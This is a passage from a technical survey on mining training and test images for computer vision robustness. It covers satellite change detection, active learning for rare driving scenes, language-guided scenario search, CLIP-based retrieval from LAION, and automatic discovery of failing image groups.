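Suppose a field has a seasonal distance of 0.8 and a long-term distance of 0.8. The ratio of long-term to seasonal distance is 1, which suggests that nothing lasting has happened. A desert with a seasonal distance of 0.1 and a long-term distance of 0.5 has a ratio of 5, which suggests a lasting change even though its images differ less. As the representation improves, the method re-estimates the changes and trains again. This loop could reinforce mistakes. If the network fails to detect new warehouses, the method will treat images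 from before and after construction as matching, and training on them will make the network even less sensitive to new warehouses.

Mall and colleagues prepared sets of 100,000 and one million images, sampled more tightly around cities, with a standard deviation of 5 km. As before, the evaluations measured transfer. With the smaller set and a ResNet-18, EuroSAT accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 90.1% for Seasonal Contrast. The change-detection score on OSCD rose from 46.8 to 50.3, and the segmentation score on DynamicEarthNet rose from 46.8 to 50.2. With a ResNet-50, the gain was smaller on EuroSAT (93.1% to 94.5%) and only 0.2 points on BigEarthNet. Some of the improvement may come from the new choice of locations.

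The BigEarthNet comparison is also uncertain. Mall and colleagues report 67.4 for Seasonal Contrast with a ResNet-18 and 69.4 for their own method, but Mañas and colleagues had reported 75.5 for Seasonal Contrast with the same network and number of images. A difference in the test probably doesn't explain the gap, because the scores for ImageNet pre-training and for an untrained network are the same in both papers. If the original figure is right, Seasonal Contrast outperforms Mall and colleagues' method on this benchmark.

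In *OPTIMUS*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether such representations separate lasting from seasonal change. They hand-labelled 300 series of satellite images, about a third of which showed a lasting change. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen changed series above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Seasonal Contrast scored 0.491 and change-aware sampling 0.494. Training the latter on OSCD's labelled changes raised its score only to 0.563.

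This casts doubt on the distance ratio as an explanation for Mall and colleagues' gains. But the test may have been unfavourable, because each image covers about 5 by 5 km and a few new buildings hardly affect a representation of the whole area.

OPTIMUS itself relies on the order of the images. Seasons repeat, so if nothing lasting has happened, images from different years are hard to put in order. Yu and colleagues trained a network on a million unlabelled series, each with 30 to 48 images from 2016 to 2023. Given two groups of images from different times, the network had to decide which group a further image was closer to in time. To detect change in a new series, they compare every image with the beginning and end of the series, which gives scores s₁ to sₙ, and calculate

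P = maxᵢ | mean(s₁, …, sᵢ) − mean(sᵢ₊₁, …, sₙ) |

Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give P = 0.73, with the break after the third image. Scores that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, as they might with the seasons, give P = 0.36. OPTIMUS reached an AUROC of 0.876, though shifting sand dunes and strong changes of light could still cause errors. Someone mining image pairs could use such a score to discard changed locations before pairing images across years, but Yu and colleagues tested it only for detecting change.

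## Finding rare night, weather and road-user scenes in driving recordings

Developers search driving recordings for single scenes that the current model handles badly, have people label them and train on the labeled scenes. They usually have no second picture to pair with such a scene, as they would with tourist photos of a cathedral, because a recording car may pass a cyclist on an unlit road in the rain only once. The model is typically an object detector, which draws a box around each car, pedestrian or bicycle and names it. Night and rain are label-preserving changes for this task, because the correct name for an object doesn't depend on the light or weather.

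An autonomous vehicle produces an estimated 4 terabytes of data an hour, according to the project page for *RefAV*, a benchmark for finding driving scenes that match a description. Most of the data shows the car driving straight down a lane. Nobody can label all of it, and a random sample would mostly contain scenes the detector already handles.

### Choosing scenes on which detectors disagree

*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built at the chip maker NVIDIA for active learning, which means using a model to choose which examples people should label next. The team wanted to improve detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. Their reference detector was trained on about 850,000 labelled images, few of which showed either at night.

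For the pool, they used recording metadata to shortlist 2 million unlabelled night images. Eight separately trained detectors then examined each image. For every position and class, a detector gives a probability p that an object of that class is centred there. The entropy of p measures how unsure the detector is, and is highest at p = 0.5:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The disagreement among E detectors, called mutual information, is the entropy of their average probability minus the average of their entropies:

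MI = H(p̄) − (1/E) Σₑ H(pₑ)

If four detectors give a probability of 0.9 and four give 0.1, the average is 0.5 and MI is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If all eight give 0.5, the average is still 0.5 but MI is zero, because the detectors are unsure but don't disagree.

An image's score was the highest value at any position. Haussmann and colleagues selected 19,000 images, about 1% of the pool, by taking the top-scoring images for pedestrians and bicycles in turn. Human experts chose another 19,000, also starting from metadata. Annotators labelled both sets, and the labelling times differed by less than 5%.

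The researchers then added 90% of one set or the other to the original training data and kept the remaining 10% of each set for testing. They repeated this with three different splits. The table shows the gain over the reference detector in weighted mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

| Test images | Added training images chosen by | Bicycle | Person | Car |
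|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets combined | Experts | +1.36 | +0.74 | +0.62 |
| Both sets combined | Disagreement | +5.94 | +3.28 | +1.07 |
| Experts' set only | Experts | +2.28 | +1.28 | +0.58 |
| Experts' set only | Disagreement | +3.18 | +1.35 | +0.28 |

The large gains on the combined sets are partly due to how the test images were chosen. About half came from the set chosen by disagreement, so they resemble the automatically selected training images. The advantage shrinks to 0.9 points for bicycles and almost nothing for pedestrians on the experts' test images, which, if anything, favour the experts' selection. The paper gives no error bars. It is safer to conclude that automatic selection did about as well as the experts, and perhaps better for bicycles, without anyone having to search through the images.

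A lack of variety may have limited the experts' results, since they tended to choose runs of consecutive frames from one video. Ranking by disagreement can also select similar images, because neighbouring frames get similar scores. In a separate experiment, Haussmann and colleagues also required the selected images to differ from one another, which improved the result by up to 0.95 points over ranking alone.

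The retrained detectors performed about the same as the reference detector on the original test set. Those results did not show the improvement at night, so the mined scenes were needed for testing as well as training.

Another experiment suggests that the proportion of difficult images matters, not just their presence. The team started with 100,000 images from a labelled collection and added 200,000 in each of three rounds. When the system could choose difficult images again, the final detector scored 73.2 with 402,000 different images, compared with 69.0 for training on all 850,000. When the system could choose only new images, its lead over random selection almost disappeared by the third round (69.5 against 69.2) because it had already taken most of the collection.

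Nobody outside the company can repeat these tests, since the recordings are private. For the night experiment, the paper reports only the improvement, so readers cannot tell how many pedestrians the detector still missed. But private data can show that selection works on raw recordings full of irrelevant images. Public research collections are much smaller, and someone has already chosen their images for labelling. *TALISMAN* (2021), for example, tests a search for rare objects and conditions on BDD100K, a public driving dataset with 70,000 training images. Other researchers can check such a test, but it does not involve finding a few useful images among millions.

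### Separating rare objects from hard ones

Images with high uncertainty scores aren't always useful. A score can be high because the detector's training data had few similar objects, which more examples can fix, or because the image contains too little information. A dark smudge that might be a pedestrian or a bush stays ambiguous however many smudges people label. Mutual information should be low when all the detectors are uncertain in the same way, but separately trained detectors often give different predictions for the same smudge, which raises the score. Taking the highest value in the image makes this worse, because one odd patch can get the whole image selected for labeling.

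In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo tried to separate the two causes. Their detectors used LiDAR, a laser scanner that records surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points. They first measured disagreement as the variance v of five detectors' confidence scores for an object, counting a missed detection as zero. They then multiplied it by a filter h:

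r = h · v

The filter is 1 if the object has more than 200 LiDAR points and is less than 50 metres away, and 0 otherwise. Here is how two imaginary scenes would score:

| Scene | Five confidence scores | Variance v | Filter h | Rareness r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, mostly hidden, 70 m away, 15 points | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.7 | 0.140 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatbed trailer in plain view, 20 m away, 900 points | 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.048 |

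Ranking by disagreement alone puts the hidden car first, although another label for it would do little to improve the detector. The filtered score selects the trailer instead, but it also gives zero to a rare object far away, even if a driver would need to notice it early.

Jiang and colleagues' second method estimates rareness directly. It takes the detector's internal features x for each object and fits a normalizing flow, a network that converts the features reversibly into values z with a simple Gaussian distribution. Because the conversion is reversible, the probability density of the original features follows exactly:

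log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term accounts for how much the conversion stretches or compresses the space around x. The rareness score is −log p(x), so an object unlike most others scores high whether or not the detectors disagree about it. The highest-scoring objects included oversized trucks and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also some wrongly labelled boxes.

To test both methods, the team used the public Waymo Open Dataset, keeping the labels for 10% of the training recordings and hiding the rest. Each method could then select 1,268 tracks for labeling, about 3% of those remaining, where a track follows one object through a recording. Vehicles longer than 7 metres, used as a known rare group, made up 2.6% of randomly chosen tracks, 13.7% of those chosen by disagreement and 24.6% after filtering. The flow model raised the share to 30.6%, or 31.9% with the filter.

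This difference carried over to training. Filtering the disagreement score raised overall average precision (AP) from 86.9 to 88.6. The researchers also tried an "oracle" that used the hidden labels to pick the objects the detector did worst on, but it scored 86.5, below the 87.3 for random selection. More labels evidently would not help the detector recognise the objects it got most wrong.

For tracks that people did not label, Jiang and colleagues could use pseudo-labels from a stronger automatic system. These worked well for ordinary vehicles but not for large ones, where AP was 43.6, compared with 60.2 with full human labelling. Human labels for the mined 3% of tracks raised large-vehicle AP by 31%, to about 57, and labelling 6% was enough to match full labelling. Human labels were therefore most valuable for rare objects, where the pseudo-labels were weakest. However, length is only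 one kind of rarity, and these results do not show how well the method finds unusual pedestrians or night scenes.

NVIDIA's simpler score may have worked without a filter because the labelled training images showed so few pedestrians and cyclists at night. Much of the disagreement probably came from this lack of examples.

### Searching for missing categories by name

Disagreement cannot reveal an object that every detector confidently ignores. If all eight give it a probability of 0.01, MI is zero. This is likely to happen with a category that the detector has never learned. Liang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, therefore used models that connect images with language, in four steps:

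1. A captioning model describes a driving image in words, and the system checks whether the description mentions a category missing from the detector's list.
2. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, searches the unlabelled pool for images that match the category's name.
3. OWL-v2, a detector that can look for any named object, draws boxes, and CLIP helps to assign their categories. The original detector then trains on these pseudo-labels.
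4. People check the new detector's predictions and correct its mistakes.

Text search found the right category in 54.5% of cases, compared with 18.9% for search by similarity to an example image. Almost half of the text search results were still wrong, so the labelling step has to filter them out as well as draw boxes. Similar searches can find difficult settings among web images.

With no human labels for the new categories, the updated detector reached an AP of 12.0 on them, compared with 9.7 for OWL-v2 itself. After people labelled ten images, AP rose to 14.2. Full human labelling gave 24.1, about twice the automatic result. The automatic process also relied on earlier supervision, since the original detector had learned from labelled images and the language models from human captions and annotations. Liang and colleagues warn that these models can describe things that are not there, and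 recommend human oversight for a system whose errors affect safety.

### Searching for events by description

Developers can search for a trailer by name, but a name is not enough to find an event such as a turning car cutting off a cyclist. They have long found such events with hand-written database queries. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan driving dataset, describes queries that combine simple facts such as speed and lane position. The researchers checked 100 results by hand for each type of scene, and revised or dropped queries that returned too many false matches. This produced 73 types of scene, but each new type required someone to write and test another query.

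*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) has a language model write the query instead. Its method, RefProg, gives the model a description and a list of hand-written functions, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "near". The model combines them into a short program that searches the tracks from an existing 3D tracker. For example, to find a jaywalker in front of the car ahead, the program looks for a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian crossing its path away from a crosswalk.

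The benchmark used to test the method pairs 10,000 descriptions with 1,000 public recordings from the Argoverse 2 dataset, each 15 to 20 seconds long. Some descriptions are of scenes that do not occur in the recording. A language model wrote most of the descriptions, but it often reversed relationships, confusing a bicycle in front of a car with a car in front of a bicycle. People spent 200 hours checking and correcting the underlying programs.

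The final version of *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026) compares several methods using HOTA-Temporal, a score from 0 to 100. The score combines how accurately a method finds the right objects with how consistently it tracks them, counting only the moments when the description applies.

| Method | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| CLIP similarity between the description and each object's picture | 17.2 |
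| Keep every object of the named category | 19.2 |
| GPT-5, given tracks and map data | 37.2 |
| RefProg | 50.1 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 53.4 |
| RefProg with perfect tracks | 64.8 |

CLIP did slightly worse than a baseline that kept every car whenever the description mentioned a car. CLIP compared the text with cropped pictures of single objects, which didn't show movement or the other vehicles involved. RefProg did much better, but tracking errors still lowered its score by about 15 points.

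RefProg also had an advantage on this benchmark, because most of the descriptions were made by combining the same kind of functions it uses. On nuPrompt, a benchmark made by others, its lead over the best earlier method was small when both used the same detector (0.265 against 0.259 on a tracking score). Davidson and colleagues found that RefProg failed on descriptions of weather and lighting when no suitable function existed. A track records where a car went but not whether the road was wet, so people had to label those conditions by hand for the benchmark.

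### Night and rain in the 2026 systems

The organisers made the 2026 competition harder by increasing the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and including both matching and non-matching recordings for every description. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists RefProg at 26.3, about half its earlier score, and the winner at 38.5. Scores from the two years are therefore not comparable. Deng and colleagues used a vision-language model to reject scenes that did not match the description, but their entry reached only 27.9.

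The third-placed system, described in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), added functions that ask a vision-language model about weather, road surface and traffic lights. For weather, the model receives one image from the front camera, since conditions rarely change within 15 seconds. These functions and new motion functions that tolerate noisy tracks together raised the validation score from 24.0 to 31.5, the largest gain from any step. Cao and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the weather functions' share of the gain is unknown. The complete system scored 36.4 in the competition.

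Searching for a whole scene by its conditions may be easier than finding a particular event within it. *SceneMiner* (2026) gives selected examples of text searches that returned night and rain scenes, the least common conditions in the nuScenes driving dataset, but it does not measure how often such searches succeed. The system also predicts how risky each scene is. Its risk predictions and text searches picked out different difficult scenes, so a developer could use both.

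HOTA-Temporal measures how well a system finds scenes, not whether training on them makes a detector more accurate at night. To test that, researchers would have to label the scenes the system found, retrain the detector on them and evaluate it on other night recordings, as Haussmann and colleagues did.

Davidson and colleagues also considered RefProg too slow for real-world use, even though all 1,000 Argoverse recordings together contain only about 4.2 hours of driving. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) reduces the work by first using CLIP to compare the description with short stretches of video. The system computes and stores the image representations once, then runs the slower program only on the best matches. Chen and Greer report that this improves speed and accuracy. But any scene that CLIP ranks too low never reaches the program, and CLIP's poor result on the RefAV benchmark suggests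 that this could happen often when a description depends on movement.

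## Searching web images by text for settings in which a classifier fails

CLIP did poorly at finding driving events, but it is better suited to finding settings such as a beach, snow or dim light, which a single photograph can show. LAION is also much larger than any public set of driving recordings, and its biggest version, LAION-5B, has about 5 billion captioned images. A developer who suspects that a dog classifier relies on lawns can search LAION for dogs in other settings, check the classifier's answers and train it on the pictures it gets wrong.

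### How a phrase retrieves a photograph

CLIP turns a phrase such as "golden retriever on a beach" into a vector t and each image into a vector v of the same length. The search ranks images by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and not on their size:

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose that the vectors had only three numbers, which measured how strongly a retriever, a beach and furniture were present. The phrase might be (2, 2, 0), and three images might score as follows:

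| Image | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever on a beach | (3, 2, 0) | 0.98 |
| Empty beach | (0, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
| Retriever on a sofa | (3, 0, 2) | 0.59 |

The search ranks a correct image first and an empty beach second. Each image gets a single score for both the object and the setting, so a strong match on one can make up for the absence of the other.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and real similarities between text and images are much lower. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) set the similarity threshold for accepting an image at 0.175 for a beach and 0.127 for grass. They chose these thresholds by looking at images with various scores, because the same score can mean a good match for one phrase and a poor match for another.

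An open-source tool called clip-retrieval searches an index of LAION's image vectors. A search can also compare the phrase with the captions rather than the images, which produces a noticeably different collection.

### AdaVision's search for failures

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built this kind of search into AdaVision, an interactive tool for finding a model's mistakes. It works in a loop:

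1. The user describes a group of images in words, and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B.
2. The user labels a small number of them according to whether the model's answer is correct.
3. The next search uses these labels to look for more images like the failures, and the user labels again.
4. When a group yields nothing new, the language model GPT-3 suggests other descriptions to try.

Suppose a classifier recognizes most retrievers on beaches but fails on wet ones standing in the surf. After the user marks a few of these failures, the search can return more images like them, for instance by averaging the phrase's vector with the vectors of the misclassified images. The user can then narrow the description to "wet golden retriever in the surf". With the group named, the developer knows what further images to collect.

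In user studies, including one with 40 people, participants found serious faults in models for classification, object detection and image captioning. The models failed on the groups of images they found two to three times as often as on groups found by automatic methods that cluster a model's errors. One such method, Domino, clusters errors by their CLIP vectors and then picks a description for each cluster. Gao and colleagues found that automatic descriptions could be as unhelpful as "a photo of setup by banana".

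A search that steers towards failures can make them look more common than they are. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 beach pictures, a rate of 10%. A good search might find 25 failures among the first 50 pictures labelled, a rate of 50%. A fair estimate requires a fresh sample of images that match the final description, chosen without steering towards failures.

To repair an image classifier, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 images found this way, about one for every 2,000 photographs in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose on unseen images from the failing groups and on shifted test sets, and it did not fall on ordinary data. If accuracy on ordinary data stayed the same, the whole improvement on shifted data is a gain in effective robustness.

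This is very little training data, but people do more than label it. Vendrow and colleagues point out that AdaVision needs a person at every step to verify the failures. That person also decides which descriptions to pursue, so the results depend partly on what users think to try.

### When the object is missing or different

Vendrow and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining pictures of an ImageNet class under a chosen condition: searching LAION with clip-retrieval, searching the web with Bing, and generating pictures. The five conditions were night, beach, snow, the colour blue and sketches. Five crowd workers looked at each grid of 48 images and selected those that showed the condition or, in a separate task, the object.

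Images retrieved from LAION showed the wanted condition about as well as generated images did, but more often lacked the object. The empty beach in the numerical example shows how this can happen. Bing's images were worse than the generated ones on both counts. Text search also works only if the pool contains the wanted picture, and Vendrow and colleagues often could not find an image showing both object and condition when the combination was unusual.

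They designed their generator, ImageNet\*, to keep the object close to its usual appearance in ImageNet. For each class, it learns a new "word" from ImageNet's training photographs, and people can then use that word in a prompt for Stable Diffusion. The images are therefore synthetic, and this comparison doesn't show that they are as useful for training as real photographs.

An image can also show both the object and the setting but differ from ImageNet in some other way. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for plates in the grass, an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. But nearly all the generated plates were also empty, while ImageNet's plates usually hold food. With ImageNet\*, which kept the food, accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% in grass, whereas accuracy on empty plates was 6%.

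The researchers photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and confirmed that emptiness was the main cause of the errors. Bing had the same bias, since a search for plates with utensils returned mostly empty plates. AdaVision's users could make this mistake too, but they could guard against it by also searching for plates without naming a setting. If the classifier fails on those too, grass is probably not the cause. Fine-tuning on the mined pictures might still correct the errors, but a developer who blamed the grass would collect the wrong images next time.

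### Selecting by caption or by picture

Retrieval errors are a reason to check every picture, but checking can make a collection too uniform. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested this by building a version of ImageNet from captions alone. They searched LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-caption pairs, and kept an image if its caption contained a name for the class and was similar enough to the class's dictionary definition. The similarity requirement helps to exclude, for example, shoes whose captions contain "puma" when the class is the animal.

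About 21 million captions contained a class name. After the similarity test and further cleaning, 822,000 images in 915 classes remained, forming a collection called LAIONet. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation set. In almost two-thirds of the classes, images of the same class were also significantly less similar to each other in LAIONet than in ImageNet. The models tended to do worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

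Shirali and Hardt explain this by how each collection selects images. Let Y be the class, X the picture, T its caption and S the decision to keep it. If the decision depends only on the caption, then once the caption is known, the decision reveals nothing more about the picture:

p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T)

A caption such as "our golden retriever at the beach" fits a close-up portrait, a wet dog shaking itself and a small shape near the horizon, so selecting by caption keeps all three. ImageNet's annotators looked at the pictures, and people choosing clear examples are more likely to accept the portrait. When images are selected this way, the formula no longer holds, and the collection ends up with too many typical views. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck because it carries much less information than the picture, so a selection based on it can use less of what the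 picture shows.

They support the explanation with three experiments:

- ImageNetV2 exists in three versions, whose images an average of 73%, 85% or 93% of crowd workers had accepted. The version with the least agreement was the most varied and most like LAIONet.
- Other researchers had recovered the original captions for about a third of ImageNet's training images. Some captions matched many other classes better than the assigned one, so text alone can't explain why those images are in ImageNet.
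- For each recovered caption, Shirali and Hardt took the image with the most similar caption in LAION. These images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of classes.

The first experiment is the most direct because it changes how strictly people judged the images and keeps the rest of the collection method similar. In the third experiment, the difference could also come from the pools, because ImageNet's recovered captions are from Flickr and LAION's are from many websites.

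LAION's selection depended on the images as well as the captions, because its CLIP filter removed image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.3. If the filter removed unusual views, an unfiltered collection would be even more varied than LAIONet.

This also affects AdaVision, which retrieves images by their own vectors. The top results for "golden retriever on a beach" are likely to be typical pictures, and the rounds of labelling help by moving the search towards failures. Searching captions might give a more varied starting set, but also more pictures in which the retriever is tiny or missing.

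### Grouping annotated scenes by context

If people have already recorded what a photograph contains, the miner doesn't have to guess whether the object is there. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) used Visual Genome, a collection of 113,018 photographs in which annotators had named the objects, their attributes and often the general setting. A program used what else the annotations recorded to sort the pictures of each class into groups such as "cat with sink" or "dog with surfboard", then removed very small groups. This left 12,868 groups in 410 classes, averaging about 200 images per group.

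MetaShift also estimates how far apart two groups are. It starts with the share of images that they have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

If 40 cat pictures contain a sink, 100 contain a tap and 30 contain both, the overlap is 30/40 = 0.75. The program connects overlapping groups in a network and calculates a distance d between groups from their positions in the network. Two groups that share few pictures can still be close if both overlap with the same other groups.

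In one experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish cats from dogs using 400 photographs. The experiment varied only the setting of the dogs in the training photographs. The training cats were always on sofas and beds, and the test always used the same 129 pictures of dogs with shelves.

| Training dogs | Distance d from the test dogs | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| With cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
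| With bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| With benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| With boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

The last figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The training images showed cats only indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, so the classifier apparently learned to treat an indoor scene as evidence for a cat. Liang and Zou also tried four training methods designed for such shifts. In all four of their classification tasks, ordinary training was best at the smallest distance. The special methods often did better at larger distances, but none was consistently best. On the hardest version of this task, the best method reached 34.1% accuracy.

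Unlike a LAION search, MetaShift relies on people having recorded both the object and its context, which is an advantage. But somebody must annotate every scene, and the groups can only use what the annotators recorded. A developer can't use MetaShift to find retrievers in sea mist unless annotations describe the mist, whereas a LAION search can use any phrase. MetaShift's method also works on other annotated collections, and produced 1,321 groups from COCO.

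### Using CLIP to search and to judge

Suppose CLIP does not recognise a retriever photographed from directly above. The picture's vector will be far from the phrase's vector, so the search will miss it. A classifier built on CLIP will probably fail on the same picture, but the developer won't find out because the search has the same weakness. The picture might not even be in LAION, since the dataset's 0.3 similarity cutoff also relied on CLIP.

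Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, give some idea of how well CLIP can judge context. They took 100 pairs of MetaShift groups that showed the same object in different contexts, and used CLIP to choose a description of the difference from an average of 66 candidates per object. The first choice named one of the two recorded contexts in 30% of cases, and the top five included one in 63%. A random first choice would be right about 3% of the time, so CLIP detects real differences. Some of the choices counted as wrong may have been reasonable, since a kitchen scene, for example, contains many things besides the one in the group's name.

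The circularity matters less when people judge the results. In AdaVision, CLIP retrieves pictures and a person decides whether the model's answer is correct, so a confirmed failure is real regardless of how CLIP found it. The search cannot show that a model has no other failures. This limit matters most for models based on CLIP, since a classifier trained in another way may fail on pictures that CLIP can easily find.

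Another reply is to use a different model for part of the process. Shirali and Hardt repeated their caption selection with MPNet, a text model trained separately from CLIP. The new version of LAIONet had 831,000 images, and ImageNet models scored 10 to 15 points lower on it than on ImageNet, so using CLIP to select captions does not explain the drop. However, Shirali and Hardt still used CLIP to measure how varied the images were, and both versions started from LAION, which was filtered with CLIP.

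*Zero-shot Retrieval* replaces the pool and the search as well. Damirchi, Rodríguez-Opazo and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to classify unlabelled images and identified the classes for which its predictions were uncertain. They searched the web for those class names, removed unsuitable pictures and trained a small classifier on the rest. Filtering was necessary because a search for the flower "Prince of Wales feathers" can return pictures of the royal family. Accuracy improved by about 15 points on datasets of car models and flowers. But the method still used CLIP's vectors to filter the pictures and its uncertainty to determine when to search, so an image that CLIP misclassifies with high confidence doesn't trigger a search.

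Automatic filtering has the same weakness, with no person to catch the mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues kept a generated image only if it matched its class name better than the lowest-scoring fifth of ImageNet's validation images for that class, so the filter would also reject about a fifth of those real photographs. Crowd workers confirmed that filtering improved the generated images on average, but they could not tell how many difficult, correct images it had removed. Dünkel and colleagues found, using images with generated weather, that this number can be large when CLIP text matching is the only filter.

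### Finding failing groups automatically

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to find these settings without human help. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, criticise methods that cluster errors first and describe them afterwards. CLIP's vectors mix many properties, so a cluster may have no clear common feature. HiBug2 instead has GPT first list properties that might matter, such as pose, background clutter and sharpness, and label every validation image with them. A program then checks the model's accuracy on each combination.

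The number of combinations grows very quickly, but HiBug2 doesn't have to check them all, because adding a condition can never make a group larger. If fewer than ten images show a white bear, for example, it can skip white bears that are also lying down. With four conditions per group, HiBug2 was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination separately.

For five ImageNet categories of bear, Chen and colleagues looked for groups of images defined by three conditions, on which a model's accuracy was at least 20 points below its average. They found 1,086 such groups for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another image-language model. One group was white teddy bears not holding anything, which the ResNet-18 tended to confuse with polar bears.

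The 1,086 groups found for the ResNet-18 overlap, and some are probably due to chance, so they don't represent 1,086 separate faults. If a model is right 80% of the time, about 3% of random groups of ten images will have an accuracy below 60%. A program that checks thousands of combinations will find many such groups even if the conditions are unrelated to the errors. Testing the groups on new images would show which ones are real.

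Chen and colleagues also used the groups to choose additional training images from a separate pool.

| Task and measure | Original | Random images added | HiBug2 images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| Pose estimation, average precision | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Object detection, mean average precision | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

In classification, random images gave 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained, so most of the improvement came from having more data. The choice of images mattered much more in object detection, where random images gave almost no improvement. These results are averages over five runs on held-out test sets, not on the standard robustness tests.

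The weakest groups also differed between classifiers. On average, the worst tenth of groups overlapped by only 31% among the three classifiers, compared with 86% among four object detectors. Images mined from one classifier's failures may therefore do little to repair another, while detectors seem to fail on largely the same scenes.

A low-scoring group still doesn't reveal why the model fails, as the empty plates showed. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that descriptions from a separate language model can be misleading because they have no connection to how the failing model reached its answer. They use concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether an image shows certain named concepts and then predict the class from those estimates alone. The effect of concept i on a prediction is

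Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ)·KL(y₀ ‖ y) + cᵢ·KL(y₁ ‖ y)

Here cᵢ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, y is the predicted distribution over classes, and y₀ and y₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent and present, respectively. KL measures how much two distributions differ. CB-SLICE selects the concepts with the largest average effect on the predictions for misclassified images, then groups images with similar errors in those concepts.

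Konforti and colleagues report that this method recovered known biases better than earlier methods. Its explanations refer to concepts the model actually uses, but it only works for models built to use such concepts, and training them requires concept labels from a person or another model. The explanations therefore cannot mention an important property that was not labeled.

Comparing discovery methods requires models whose failures are known in advance. *dcbench* provides 886 such cases, each with a trained ResNet-18 and predefined groups on which it performs badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found that its own method identified these groups more precisely than Domino and two other methods. The failures were deliberately created through rare examples, misleading correlations and wrong labels, so success on them is only partial evidence that a method can find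 unplanned failures.

*GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark of real object detector failures that experts marked in the images. Its discovery method uses a language model to propose failure patterns and a vision-language model to look for image regions that fit them. *VISLIX* (2025) lets a person explore a detector's errors visually and search them in ordinary language.

Any method that examines a fixed set of images misses failures that the set does not contain. HiBug2 partly addresses this by having GPT propose further groups likely to cause errors, and the ResNet-18 performed 18.4% worse on these groups than overall. *FailureAtlas* (2025) also criticizes fixed test sets and actively explores prompts, but it looks for failures in image generators, where a program can write any prompt.

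Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, apply active search to models that answer questions about images. They use reinforcement learning to train a second model to generate questions that the first will answer incorrectly, adapting to its earlier answers. The search runs without human intervention, but its images come from a given collection, so it can find a failure in an unusual setting only if the collection contains a picture of that setting.

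## Adding large uncurated image collections to training

Random images gave most of the improvement in HiBug2's classification experiment. If that holds more widely, developers may not need to search for images with dusk, snow or odd camera angles. They could instead add a huge image collection to the training data and rely on it to contain such variations. Since nobody has labelled these images for the task, researchers either give them pseudo-labels or use them for pretraining, which means training a general image network before teaching it the task.

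### Pseudo-labels against adversarial changes

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used pseudo-labels to protect classifiers against adversarial edits, which are small pixel changes calculated to cause an error. An edit could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. These edits are synthetic, but the experiments are informative here because the researchers varied how many images they took from a large, uncurated pool.

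Their labelled data came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes, such as dog, deer and frog. The pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, the result of web searches for 75,062 words with no human checking. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labelled part of this pool. The selection had four steps:

1. A program removed about a million images that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image.
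2. It kept images from searches for a class name or a narrower term, such as a breed of dog. About 2 million remained, half of them from searches for dogs.
3. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored each image, and the program dropped those with a probability below 0.5 for their class.
4. The program took the 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 highest-scoring images per class, repeating some where a class had too few.

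The first step affected the results. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers removed only exact duplicates, and accuracy under attack was 0.5 to 2 points higher.

The training objective relies on splitting the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + P(some permitted edit changes the prediction)

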